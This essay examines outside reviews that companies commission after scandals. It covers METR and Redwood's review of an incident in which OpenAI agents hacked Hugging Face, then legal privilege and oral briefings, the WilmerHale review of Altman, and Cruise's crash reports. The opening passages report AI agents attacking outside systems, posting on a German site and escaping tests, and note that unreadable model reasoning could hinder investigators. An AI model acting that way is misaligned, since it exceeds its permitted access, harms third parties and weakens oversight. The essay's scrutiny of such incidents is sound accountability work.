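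The report states on its first page that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing further that was important to the reviewers' conclusions. This assurance is valuable because the people who signed it had seen the missing passages. But it covers only their conclusions, which answered the seven questions in the agreement. Details of how OpenAI trained a model might not affect an account of what its agents did in July, but they might matter a great deal in explaining why the agents did it.

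OpenAI also commented on the drafts, and the reviewers made corrections and changed the structure, emphasis and tone. They wrote in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident. They said this had "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, but they stood by their substantive claims.

A reviewer who refuses a fee still depends on the sponsor, though few would admit this in print. METR needs companies to give it access, just as a law firm needs clients.

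### Three roles in one affair

OpenAI published its technical report on 26 August, the same day METR and Redwood published theirs. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) lists OpenAI's report at 37 pages and METR and Redwood's at 91. The reviewers had not seen OpenAI's report before it came out, and it was not their job to confirm it.

The security company CrowdStrike had a different role. OpenAI says it engaged outside advisers, including CrowdStrike, to validate key findings and suggest improvements. Its public statement, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), says the advisers helped validate its understanding of the incident.

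The three roles give readers different reasons for trust. OpenAI had the widest access and the most to protect. CrowdStrike may have examined the evidence closely, and its reputation would suffer if it had approved something false. But readers learn of its approval from OpenAI, in a phrase that doesn't identify the findings CrowdStrike checked or mention any disagreement. METR and Redwood saw less than OpenAI did, but they described their methods, listed their doubts and signed the result.

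The investigators could also keep talking about the incident. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of them called it a major warning shot, speaking personally and not for an employer or the other investigators. The lawyers who reviewed Altman's firing have said nothing comparable in public.

### The critics and the replies

In comments on the version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* posted on the forum LessWrong, one reader objected that the team was far too small and the scope far too narrow. The reader said it recalled the review of Altman's conduct, which they considered more of a cover-up. Another argued that nobody should call the report independent when OpenAI could redact it and could refuse to invite the same people next time, but still thought the team had done a great job with what it had.

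Another reader replied that OpenAI had let the team return twice when the first round of access was not enough. This is a good answer to the complaint about time and data, since the share of relevant activity in the logs rose from roughly 30% to more than 90%. The complaints about the dates, the locked model and the conduct of OpenAI's staff still stand, because the extra visits did not change any of those limits.

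Greg Casar, a Democrat in the House of Representatives, asked OpenAI for the logs on 10 August. The company replied on 31 August by pointing to material that it and others had published, including the METR and Redwood report, but it declined to hand over the logs. The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) also reports the refusal. In a letter of 2 September, Casar (2026) called the response insufficient and wrote that six days of supervised access for "hand-picked investigators" was no substitute for public release.

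OpenAI had a plausible reason not to publish everything, since records of successful break-ins could help someone repeat them. That is a weaker reason for refusing to show the records to Congress in confidence. The exchange also shows that a review can serve its sponsor in a way the reviewers didn't choose. METR and Redwood had written at length about the limits of their evidence, and OpenAI then cited their work when asked for the evidence itself.

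On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal sent OpenAI a longer list of questions and asked for answers by 24 September. Blumenthal (2026) cited *The New York Times* for the claim that the company had dictated the terms of the audit and allowed data from only one week. He asked whether OpenAI had restricted the reviewers' access or denied them anything they requested, and whether they had received complete logs for the whole affair.

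METR had already answered much of this in its report. OpenAI did restrict access, it did not at first supply the broader data that the reviewers requested on 3 August, and they never had logs for the whole affair. Blumenthal's question about a German website was harder to answer from the report. He wrote that researchers had found nearly 20,000 posts on the abandoned site by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's, and that the researchers believed the company had known by June. If they are right, the posts began before the period that nearly all of METR's logs covered. The report was not a full account of what the agents did, though the reviewers had not claimed that the agents did nothing elsewhere.

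Blumenthal also warned in the letter, citing a post by Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood, that technical changes in OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, could make similar investigations harder in future. Much of what METR and Redwood learned came from reading the agents' reasoning. If later models do more of their reasoning in a form that people can't read, reviewers could understand less even with better terms and access to every log.

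### Access required by law

Blumenthal wrote that the affair showed the need for mandatory independent auditing and oversight, which his proposed Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would require. One of the LessWrong commenters similarly suggested that AI companies should have to submit to an investigation once an incident passes a set level of severity. The commenter cited the National Transportation Safety Board, the American agency that investigates air crashes whether or not the airline agrees.

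A legal duty to have an audit would not by itself remove the limits at OpenAI. A company could comply by choosing a friendly auditor, setting a narrow date range and denying access to the main model. To improve on the METR agreement, a law would have to let investigators pursue evidence beyond the original dates, require the company to preserve the models and logs, and give someone outside the company the final decision on redactions. It would also have to specify who may run a dangerous model again, and under what security.

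Some existing powers address a different problem. The Next Web points out that Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the EU market. That could matter a great deal for a product in use, but it would have done little about the model behind most of the July attack, which OpenAI had never released.

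Legally forcing companies to give reviewers access also has drawbacks. Inspectors who can copy a company's most valuable models are a security risk. Legal disputes over access can take months, while METR and Redwood published four weeks after agreeing on terms. The reviewers found OpenAI's researchers forthcoming, but employees may be less so if they expect their answers to be used in a prosecution. A law could limit these problems by copying British public inquiries, which usually ask for evidence informally and issue a summons only if that fails.

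### When the reviewer becomes a witness

American regulators already have some power to compel evidence and may use it on reviewers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on 30 September that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies over possible risks to consumers. It had opened the investigation that summer, according to *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (CBS News, 2026). *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reported that the investigation also covered the nonprofit METR and that the agency was expected to demand information within weeks. *Scoop* (Curi, 2026) reported that the FTC had sent subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic by 15 October.

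METR probably has documents that would interest the FTC. The reviewers sent OpenAI several versions of their report, and the company returned them with comments and redactions. Those drafts could show what the reviewers first wrote and what OpenAI wanted removed.

A company deciding whether to invite METR after its next incident would have to consider that each draft and interview note would become a record it did not control and that a regulator might obtain. It could decide against inviting METR, or invite it on worse terms, allowing only one short visit and no notes to leave the building. It might also prefer a law firm, since legal privilege generally doesn't cover a research group's work.

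The added risk may be smaller than it seems. The FTC can demand the logs from OpenAI directly, so keeping researchers out wouldn't keep the underlying facts from the agency. The reviewers' files add an independent reading of those facts and a history of the edits. That history would pose little risk to a company that had asked only for the removal of trade secrets, but more to one that had asked reviewers to soften their conclusions.

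Anthropic may soon have to make this choice, since it has reported its own incidents of AI agents escaping from tests and attacking other systems. If it invites outside researchers on terms at least as open as OpenAI's while the FTC is investigating, the fear of scaring companies off will look exaggerated.

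## Oral briefings, written reports and legal privilege

If a law firm had done METR's work, it could usually have refused to give a regulator its drafts and interview notes. This is a large part of why companies hire lawyers to investigate them, even when the questions (who told whom what, and when) take no legal training to answer. It also helps explain why some lawyers deliver their findings only orally.

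### What the law protects

American law gives internal investigations two kinds of protection. One is attorney–client privilege, which Strassberg and Spillane, partners at the law firm Goodwin, describe as covering what a client and a lawyer tell each other in confidence so that the client can get legal advice. The privilege applies equally to advice given in speech, by email or by text message.

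When the client is a company, it is less obvious whose conversations with its lawyers are privileged. The Supreme Court addressed this in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981). Upjohn, a drug maker, had learned of questionable payments to foreign officials. Its lawyers sent managers a questionnaire and interviewed them, and the tax authorities demanded the answers. A lower court had limited the privilege to officers who played a "substantial role" in deciding the company's legal response. The Supreme Court rejected that limit because the people who know what happened are often more junior. The privilege covers what employees tell the company's lawyers on their superiors' orders, as long as the employees know the purpose is to get legal advice for the company.

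The privilege belongs to the company, so an executive who confides in its lawyers can't stop a later board from disclosing what he said. It also protects only the conversation, not the facts discussed in it. If a chief executive tells the lawyers that he misled the board, the company can keep that interview secret, but he must still answer truthfully if an opponent asks him under oath whether he misled the board.

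The other protection, known as work product, covers papers that lawyers prepare because they expect litigation, such as interview notes and draft reports. An opponent who badly needs a fact and can't get it elsewhere may persuade a judge to order the release of some of these papers. Judges are much more reluctant to release notes that show what the lawyer was thinking.

Both protections depend on why the company hired the lawyers, and companies usually have several reasons. FirstEnergy, an Ohio electricity company, ran two internal investigations after prosecutors charged an Ohio politician in a bribery case that implicated the company. Its shareholders sued and asked for the results. A district judge ordered the company to produce every document it had withheld (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Upholds Privilege in Internal Investigations*, 2025). *6th Circuit FirstEnergy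 Ruling Protects Key Legal Privileges* (Goldstein and Kutcher, 2025) explains that the judge thought the lawyers could have been acting as business or personnel advisers. The company had needed to satisfy its auditor and decide which executives to dismiss.

A federal appeals court overturned the order in October 2025. According to Mondaq's *Sixth Circuit Restores Privilege Protections in In re FirstEnergy Corp. Mandamus Decision*, the court held that privilege depends on whether the company sought legal advice, regardless of what it later did with that advice. The National Law Review reports that the court also treated the papers as work product because FirstEnergy had good reason to expect litigation.

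That decision came 19 months after OpenAI announced the result of WilmerHale's review. Using a review to help decide whether to keep a chief executive looks a lot like the employment decisions that troubled the Ohio judge. In California's federal courts, a communication with both legal and business purposes is privileged only if the legal purpose was the main one. A careful lawyer therefore could not have promised OpenAI in early 2024 that a written report would stay secret.

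### How a company loses the protection

A company usually waives privilege when it shows protected material to an outsider. Companies have often wanted to show it to one outsider and withhold it from the rest, typically to prove to a prosecutor that they are cooperating. Lawyers call this selective waiver, and most federal appeals courts don't allow it.

The leading case in California arose from a dispute between DC Comics and the heirs of Superman's creators. Marc Toberoff, a film producer and lawyer, was managing the heirs' legal claims. A lawyer who had worked for him for about three months copied files and sent them to DC. Toberoff asked federal prosecutors to investigate and gave them the documents after the prosecutors promised in writing not to share the papers with private parties unless a law or a court required it. DC then asked for everything the prosecutors had received.

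*In re Pacific Pictures Corporation* (O'Scannlain, 2012), a decision of the Ninth Circuit appeals court, held that Toberoff had lost the privilege against DC as well. The court reasoned that privilege exists to make clients frank with their lawyers, and that selective waiver doesn't make them any franker but only encourages them to give papers to the government. The prosecutors' promise didn't help Toberoff either, because an agreement made long after the legal advice could not have encouraged him to be frank when he sought it.

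Nine other federal appeals courts had already rejected selective waiver. The Eighth Circuit had accepted it in 1978, fearing that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate. O'Scannlain replied that companies had evidently kept hiring them without selective waiver. Under the rule rejecting it, if OpenAI gave a written report to one government agency, Musk could ask for a copy.

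Giving a briefing orally instead of in writing does not remove the risk of losing legal privilege. In 2012 the Kentucky company General Cable found accounting errors at its Brazilian subsidiary. It hired the law firm Morgan Lewis to investigate and reported itself to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). In October 2013 the firm's lawyers orally summarised 12 witness interviews for SEC staff, according to Cohen & Gresser's *Mom (as Always) Was Right*. The SEC later sued former employees, who demanded the firm's interview notes and memoranda for their defence.

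In *SEC v. Herrera* (2017), a federal magistrate judge in Florida ruled for the employees. He saw little or no difference between handing over a memorandum and reading out its substance, so the firm had to produce the memoranda and the lawyers' underlying notes. Two other disclosures did not waive protection. One was a slide presentation for the SEC that contained only facts, including the names of the people interviewed. The other was interview material the firm shared with General Cable's accountants, who had a common interest with the company, as NYU's *Oral Downloads of Interview Memoranda to Government Regulators Waive Work Product Protection* explains.

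In *Preserving Privilege in Government Investigations in Light of SEC v. Herrera*, the WilmerHale lawyers Johnson, McGuire and daCunha (2018) advised that companies could probably share general conclusions without losing the protection, but that detailed summaries of individual interviews could destroy it. Although the advice was about disclosures to the government, OpenAI's public summary of WilmerHale's findings, released six years later, fits it closely. The summary gives conclusions and doesn't repeat what any witness said.

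Johnson and colleagues also pointed out that privilege doesn't cover the historical facts. OpenAI could therefore have used its own emails to publish an account of what Altman had told the board about the release of ChatGPT, and when, while keeping the lawyers' interviews and advice secret. Such an account might have helped someone suing the company, which is a reason for caution.

### The case for writing nothing down

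*Herrera* can explain why a public summary would contain little detail, but not why the directors got no written report. The directors act for the client, so their own lawyers can tell them everything, in writing or orally, without disclosing anything to an outsider.

The argument against a written report is that it can do more damage if privilege fails. A judge may decide that the review served mainly business purposes, or that the company waived privilege by telling a regulator too much. If a written report exists, the company's opponent then receives a document in which the company's own lawyers set out the worst facts in order, with names. If the lawyers only gave an oral briefing, the opponent has to question the people who heard it, perhaps two years later, and gets only what they remember. A written report can also leak. And if the company changes hands or goes bankrupt, the new owners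 or the trustee generally take control of its privilege and can publish what the old board wanted to keep secret.

OpenAI had particular reasons to worry. Bloomberg's *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024), citing *The Wall Street Journal*, reported that the SEC had sent the company a subpoena in December 2023 and asked senior officials to preserve documents. OpenAI hired WilmerHale that month. BusinessLIVE (2024) reported that the regulator was also seeking internal records from current and former directors. The reports appeared at the end of February 2024. Musk filed his first lawsuit, in a San Francisco state court, on 29 February, and OpenAI announced the result of the review eight days later.

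In that position, a single written sentence could have created legal risk. If WilmerHale had written that Altman gave the directors an incomplete account of some project, the SEC's lawyers would have wanted to know whether investors had received the same account, even if the report added that the omission was minor and that he later corrected it.

Some lawyers also argue that witnesses speak more freely if they know that no report will quote them. This argument seems weaker, because interviewers normally take notes anyway, and a court can order the disclosure of those notes too, as in *Herrera*.

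A written report would have been riskiest for OpenAI in the spring of 2024, when the SEC had recently taken an interest in the company and Musk had just sued it. OpenAI could have asked WilmerHale for one after that danger had passed. It could also have kept a single copy at the law firm's office for directors to read, which would have reduced the risk of a leak but not of a court order. The Powers committee wrote its long report on Enron during lawsuits and federal investigations, although Enron was by then bankrupt and had less to protect.

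### Who has nothing to check

An oral report mainly disadvantages people who weren't at the briefing, such as OpenAI's later directors. Accounts conflict over whether those directors ever heard the findings. Even if they did, they have no written text to consult if someone makes a new complaint about Altman.

Judges have the same difficulty when reviewers report only orally, because nobody can catch an omission if nobody else can establish what the reviewers included. Strine, the judge in the Oracle case, could compare the committee's report with what the shareholders' lawyers later found, and so could see how much it had left out about the accused directors' ties to Stanford.

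As a result, the public record of the firing is now lopsided. MLex's *US judge orders OpenAI to provide documents about Altman's firing* (2025) reports that in July 2025 a magistrate judge ordered the company to produce records about the firing. That October, according to MLex (2025), Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers upheld an order that Sutskever hand over a memo about Brockman that the board had read before it fired Altman. Courts could order the accusers' case to be produced because it was in writing. WilmerHale's answer to the accusations, if it gave one, exists only in the memories of those who heard it and perhaps in the firm's notes. If that answer favoured Altman, the lack of a written report has hurt him too.

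The firm may well have kept its interview notes, and OpenAI should still have the 30,000 documents, so a second investigation could start from those. But the notes record what the witnesses said and may not show why the lawyers believed one witness over another or what standard they applied.

### Sword and shield

Legal privilege lets a company keep its lawyers' advice confidential. But if the company tells a court that its lawyers investigated and found nothing seriously wrong, it cannot then refuse to reveal what they examined. Lawyers call doing both using privilege as a sword and a shield. The company usually has to either stop relying on the lawyers' conclusion or disclose the records behind it.

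In November 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang applied a strict version of this rule to OpenAI in the copyright lawsuits that authors and news publishers had brought against it in New York. The plaintiffs wanted to know why OpenAI had deleted data taken from a pirate library, and Wang ordered the company to turn over all its in-house lawyers' communications about the deletion. Bloomberg Law's *In Rare Move, OpenAI Must Share Lawyer Records* (2025) called the order extraordinarily rare and reported that OpenAI would appeal.

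According to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025), the judge held that OpenAI had put its own good faith at issue by denying that any infringement was wilful. It therefore could not use privilege to block questions about its state of mind. OpenAI replied that it would not rely on any particular conversation with its lawyers, but the judge considered that irrelevant. This reasoning is rather sweeping, because almost any company accused of wilful wrongdoing will deny it.

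The rule has much less force outside court. Taylor and Summers cited the WilmerHale review in *The Economist* in May 2024 to defend Altman, and they did not have to disclose anything more. An older case shows how courts tend to treat such statements. With Claus von Bülow's consent, his lawyer published a book about his defence, and an opponent in a later lawsuit asked for their other conversations. In 1987 a federal appeals court in New York held that von Bülow had given up privilege only for what was in the book, since he had not used the book against anyone in court. A company can therefore usually quote a favourable conclusion to investors and journalists for years, and it faces the choice only when it wants a judge or jury to hear that conclusion.

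### The ruling in Musk v. Altman

In February 2026, Musk asked Judge Gonzalez Rogers to keep the WilmerHale review from the jury in his lawsuit against OpenAI. PYMNTS's *Musk Moves to Exclude Law Firm’s OpenAI Probe From Jury* (2026), relaying Reuters, reports that Musk argued OpenAI planned to present a one-sided summary of the review while limiting his side's ability to examine its scope and independence. He also feared that jurors would trust a prominent firm's reputation instead of weighing the facts themselves.

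On 25 March, the judge granted part of Musk's request in *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) of the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Musk had given three grounds: unfair prejudice, selective disclosure of privileged material, and hearsay, which is roughly an out-of-court statement that one side offers as proof of what it asserts.

The judge allowed witnesses to testify that OpenAI had consulted lawyers about Altman's dismissal, since an organisation's reliance on legal advice is neither surprising nor controversial. She barred defence witnesses from saying that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation on which OpenAI relied. OpenAI also could not describe the scope or nature of the review to strengthen its case, because that "would require a mini-trial on the investigation itself". She saw no basis for admitting five exhibits, including the board's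 resolutions, the press release announcing the results and a social media post by Murati.

*Ketamine, WilmerHale Probe Off Limits In Musk-OpenAI Trial* (Atkins, 2026) reported that the investigation was excluded from the trial. That is right, except that jurors could still hear that OpenAI had talked to lawyers.

Gonzalez Rogers did not rule on whether the review was thorough, honest or independent. She also did not decide whether OpenAI had waived privilege, although Musk had complained of selective disclosure. She took much the same approach to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who had investigated OpenAI's restructuring and had not objected to it. Witnesses could mention the negotiations with them but not the outcome, partly because neither side had called anyone from those offices for the other to cross-examine.

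She was more lenient about Toner and McCauley's article in *The Economist*. They had written it themselves, so lawyers could question them about it, and Musk could use their testimony. The jury therefore heard about a "toxic culture of lying", but OpenAI could not reply that WilmerHale had investigated and that the board had kept Altman.

Musk's lawyers focused heavily on Altman's credibility in their closing argument, according to Litigation Daily's *Litigators of the Week* (2026). Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, told the publication that the answer was to rely on facts the jury had heard and seen; the review could not supply any such facts.

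A written report might not have changed the ruling. It would probably have been hearsay too, and the jury could have needed days to understand 300 pages and the objections to them. But OpenAI could at least have offered to disclose the whole report and have one of its authors testify. Disclosing an oral report in full would have required OpenAI to produce the lawyers' notes and let Musk's side question everyone who was in the room.

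The jurors decided the case on time limits, finding that Musk had waited too long to sue. Litigation Daily reports that Musk then asked for permission to appeal early and that OpenAI opposed the request.

### What shareholders can inspect

Before any trial, shareholders can use Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law to inspect a company's books and records for a proper purpose, meaning one connected with their interest as shareholders. Those who want to investigate wrongdoing must show a credible basis for suspecting it, which is much less than proof. They often use the records to decide whether to bring a derivative suit like the ones involving Zapata and Oracle.

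Until 2025 the law did not define "books and records", so judges had considerable freedom. They usually began with formal papers such as board minutes and went further if those weren't enough. In *KT4 Partners v. Palantir* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court let a shareholder see emails because the software company Palantir had handled the relevant business informally. In 2014, the same court made Walmart hand over privileged papers about its internal investigation of alleged bribery in Mexico. It applied the *Garner* exception, which can sometimes let shareholders see privileged material if they show good cause.

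Since Delaware amended section 220 in March 2025, shareholders who request company records must describe their purpose and the records they want with reasonable particularity, and they can normally get only records on a fixed list. For a commissioned review, the important entries are the minutes of board and committee meetings, records of what the directors decided, and materials the directors received in connection with those decisions. The list also includes questionnaires about directors' independence, which could reveal some conflicts of interest on a special committee.

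If a company has no minutes, a judge can order it to produce the nearest equivalent. A shareholder who wants other records, such as emails, must now show a compelling need and prove by clear and convincing evidence that those specific records are essential.

A written report that a committee used in reaching its decision falls within the list, although the company could still claim privilege, which the shareholder would have to overcome. An oral briefing may leave no record except the resolution and a line in the minutes noting that the lawyers spoke and the directors asked questions. Before 2025, a judge who found such minutes useless could have turned to emails fairly readily. A company can now argue that because it has minutes, however short, the shareholder must meet the higher standard to get anything more. The amendments therefore give boards another reason to prefer an oral briefing.

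Shareholders are unlikely to learn what WilmerHale found about Altman through Section 220. The special committee belonged to OpenAI's nonprofit, which has no shareholders. The for-profit company has shareholders, but their inspection rights can extend to its subsidiaries, not to the nonprofit that controls it. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities and would have a better claim to ask for the findings.

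Anthropic's shareholders are in a stronger position because Anthropic itself is incorporated in Delaware. If its board commissions a review after a scandal, any shareholder with a credible suspicion of wrongdoing can ask for the committee's minutes and any written material the reviewers gave the directors.

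## What companies publish and what they do next

Only shareholders can use inspection rights, so everyone else depends on what a company chooses to publish. Cruise, a robotaxi company that General Motors controlled, published its lawyers' full report after one of its driverless cars dragged a woman along a San Francisco street in October 2023. State and federal authorities also investigated, and their conclusions offer a rare outside check on a commissioned review.

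### What Cruise told its regulators

The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, and the next day the company hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel. The firm's report, which Cruise (2024) released the following January, traces almost hour by hour how the company came to leave out the fact that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

On the evening of 2 October, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian who was crossing against the signal. The impact threw her into the next lane, and the driver fled. A driverless Cruise car in that lane hit her at about 18.6 miles per hour, stopped for less than a tenth of a second and then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

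More than 100 Cruise employees had heard about the dragging by the next morning, when the company began briefing officials from the mayor's office, the DMV and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Cruise's representatives planned to play a 45-second video of the whole accident, let it "speak for itself" and answer questions. But a poor internet connection probably kept the officials from seeing the end of the video clearly. The officials didn't ask about the dragging, and nobody from Cruise mentioned it. That afternoon the video played properly for the city's transport, police and fire departments, who saw the dragging and asked about it.

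Cruise showed journalists a video that stopped just before its own car hit the woman, and kept using that video for hours after obtaining the full version. Its leaders were preoccupied with correcting early news reports that had blamed the Cruise car for the first collision.

The company also had to describe the accident to NHTSA in writing, including "post-crash details". A paralegal who didn't know about the dragging drafted the first report, and the message asking for approval went to two lawyers and a communications director. The paralegal filed the second report a week later without review, stating that there was nothing new. Cruise first mentioned the dragging in the third report, on 3 November, after GM urged it to.

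### What Quinn Emanuel concluded

Cruise gave the lawyers unlimited access to its staff and documents. They reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. Their report is 105 pages long before the technical appendix, names many of the people involved and reproduces their messages. OpenAI published only a press release about WilmerHale's review.

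The lawyers blamed poor leadership, bad judgment, a lack of coordination and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators. They found that nobody had taken charge of telling the authorities everything. Employees told the lawyers that the chief executive, Kyle Vogt, had wanted a four-second clip showing only the Nissan hitting the woman. The lawyers found no sign that anyone had shown the clip to the DMV.

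The lawyers were less critical on the most serious question, concluding that the evidence so far did not establish that employees had intended to mislead regulators. Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video on the day of the briefing and played it for the city, so hiding it from another agency would have made little sense. However, the lawyers had heard second-hand that an employee who attended the DMV meeting said something like "we dodged a bullet" afterwards. They reasoned that the employee's relief didn't prove there had been a plan to mislead the DMV. That's true, but someone who is relieved that a regulator missed a fact and then stays quiet has at that point decided to leave the regulator misinformed.

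The lawyers did not interview any regulators. DMV officials said Cruise had not shown them the full video, but several Cruise employees said it had. A forensic review couldn't settle the matter, so the lawyers relied on the employees' recollections and the company's messages and concluded that Cruise had probably played it, or tried to. They added that this hardly mattered, because Cruise should have described the dragging to the DMV.

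Another gap is that the lawyers examined Cruise far more closely than its parent, GM, which was one of the firm's clients in the review. In *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*, Bryant Walker Smith (2024) points out that they quoted Cruise's internal discussions at length but included nothing about GM's, and almost nothing about dealings between the two companies. Readers learn that GM pressed Cruise to correct its reporting, but not who at GM did so or what they knew. Quinn Emanuel had also represented GM in other matters, according to Local News Matters. None of this shows that GM did anything wrong.

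### The departures came first

Many of the people the report criticised had already left Cruise when it was published. In its announcement of the findings, Cruise said that nine people had left in December, including leaders of its legal, government affairs, operations and safety teams. The chief executive, the chief product officer and the vice president of communications had also left since the accident. Quinn Emanuel, which counted only employees involved directly or indirectly in briefing regulators, found 11 departures.

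The boards of Cruise and GM acted before they had a written report, relying on the lawyers' oral updates and recommendations, one of which was to assess the senior leaders. Oral reporting can therefore lead to drastic action. But because a written report followed, outsiders could see why people had lost their jobs.

It is also easier for a company to publish harsh criticism of people who have left than of people who still run it. Cruise's new managers accepted every conclusion, which they could do without admitting any fault of their own. At OpenAI, the chief executive under review was back in his job before WilmerHale began its work.

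On the day the December departures took effect, Cruise announced it was cutting 24% of its workforce. The review may have missed some evidence as a result, since the cuts were one reason a few employees and contractors were unavailable for interview. Quinn Emanuel didn't consider those interviews essential.

### The engineers' report

Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find out why the car had moved. Exponent inspected the car, analysed its data and met Cruise's engineers many times. It found no hardware fault that could have contributed.

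The car had tracked both the pedestrian and the Nissan correctly before they collided. In the last second before the car hit her, it mostly lost track of the woman, who was lying on the road. Its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane, so the software recorded a collision from the side instead of the front. The car was meant to pull out of traffic after a side collision and make an emergency stop after a frontal one. A map error also contributed, because the software failed to recognise that the car was already in the outermost lane.

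These findings matched Cruise's own analysis. Cruise had acted on that analysis in November, before Exponent finished its review, by recalling the software in 950 vehicles.

Cruise published Exponent's report with heavy redactions. Smith noted that the company had even blacked out the number of cameras on the car, and asked what it could gain by hiding this. Competitors might have learned something from the technical passages, but the number of cameras seems unlikely to be a serious secret, since they are visible on the outside of the car.

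Splitting the work between two firms left a larger gap. Quinn Emanuel declined to assess whether Cruise's cars and safety processes were sound and left that to engineers, but Exponent's engineers excluded the company's overall safety systems, culture and technology from their review. A reader of both reports would learn why the car dragged the woman and which employees knew, but not whether Cruise should have had driverless cars on the road at all.

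### The state regulator's check

The California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates passenger services, also held that Cruise had withheld information from it for 15 days. Its *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023), issued on 1 December, ordered the company to show why it should not face a penalty. Cruise offered to pay $75,000. The CPUC's *Administrative Law Judge's Ruling on Motion of Cruise LLC* (2024) then required Cruise to file the Quinn Emanuel report and bring someone with personal knowledge of it to a hearing.

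Cruise had already told the commission that the findings would be public, so the order probably didn't cause their release, but it did bring one of the reviewers before a judge. During an hour of polite questions at the February 2024 hearing, Judge Robert Mason got John Potter, a Quinn Emanuel lawyer, to say that the "us versus them" attitude had "permeated" all ranks of the company, Local News Matters reported. That was a stronger statement than the one in the written report, which took three months of work for Cruise and attributed the attitude only to "certain" employees.

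The hearing was also limited because Cruise had not waived legal privilege for its dealings with Quinn Emanuel, only for the report and for its in-house lawyers' communications up to 3 November. As a result, outsiders could not compare the report with earlier drafts or find out what Cruise had said about them.

When Mason asked why Cruise shouldn't pay more, company president Craig Glidden immediately raised the offer to $112,500, or $7,500 for each of the 15 days. This was the maximum the commission could impose, according to Claims Journal (2024). Glidden also asked for "credit" for the company's own investigative work.

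San Francisco's transport agency objected to the settlement. In *Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency on Cruise LLC's Offer* (2024), the agency called the two commissioned reports inaccurate and incomplete, though it identified few specific errors. It argued more persuasively against Quinn Emanuel's view that the meeting where city officials saw the whole video was evidence of Cruise's good faith. The agency asked the commission to gather more evidence or hold the full hearing it had planned.

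The commission approved the settlement in June 2024. SFist (2024) criticized the commission for turning down an independent investigation and relying on a report that Cruise had paid for. Mason's stated reason was that a settlement would free the commission's staff to supervise Cruise instead of fighting it in court. That is reasonable for a small fine, but the settlement left some disputes open. For example, a CPUC analyst swore that a Cruise employee never offered her the video, but Quinn Emanuel found company messages suggesting that he did.

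### The federal check

In NHTSA's *Consent Order* of September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million over the two written reports that omitted the dragging. NHTSA asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both. Cruise had also reviewed its earlier crash reports and found four others that needed more detail, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Quinn Emanuel had not looked for such cases, because Cruise had asked it about only one accident.

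In November 2024 Cruise settled a criminal charge. The company admitted giving NHTSA a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the agency's investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 fine and, for three years, to run a compliance programme and report on it annually. If it broke the agreement, prosecutors could take the charge to court.

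This appears to conflict with the finding that nobody had been shown to intend to mislead, but only over the first written report, which was the subject of the charge. Quinn Emanuel had blamed the omission in that report on an unsupervised paralegal and on lawyers who misunderstood the rules. Prosecutors agreed with Quinn Emanuel about the meeting, accepting that employees had tried to show NHTSA the full video and that technical trouble had prevented it.

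A company's admission is imperfect evidence of what anyone was thinking. Companies sometimes accept a charge to avoid the cost of a trial, and the prosecutors' announcement didn't identify who had the intent. Still, prosecutors had federal agents, witnesses and some privileged documents to work with, and after their investigation Cruise admitted to an intent that its own lawyers had said the evidence did not establish. The admission undercuts the lawyers' conclusion most favorable to Cruise, though their chronology held up well.

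Readers of the published report could have predicted this. It includes a draft answer that a Cruise lawyer wrote for a staff meeting, which explained the omission by saying that the crash report was only meant to notify NHTSA that a crash had occurred. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the plain wording of the rule. The firm included evidence against its own mildest finding, which let readers reach a harsher one. If Cruise had published only a short summary, readers would have seen the finding about intent but not the evidence against it.

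Publishing also helped Cruise get some leniency, although companies tend to think of it mainly as a legal risk. The prosecutors gave "making the findings of that investigation public" as one of their reasons for settling, along with the company's cooperation and the departure of the employees responsible. But Cruise had much less to lose by publishing than a company whose secrets have not come out, because the DMV had already publicly accused it of hiding the dragging and stopped its business in California.

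### Meta's long reports and its short one

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has commissioned several assessments and published some in much more detail than others. Because the same company made each of these decisions, comparing them is fairer than comparing Cruise with OpenAI.

The earliest was a civil rights audit of Facebook, which ran from 2018 to 2020. The company ordered it at the urging of civil rights groups and published all three reports. In the last one, the auditors, led by the civil rights lawyer Laura Murphy, called some of Facebook's decisions serious setbacks for civil rights. Their main example was the company's refusal to remove posts by President Trump about voting and protests. Mark Zuckerberg had personally defended that refusal, and he was still chief executive when the company published the report.

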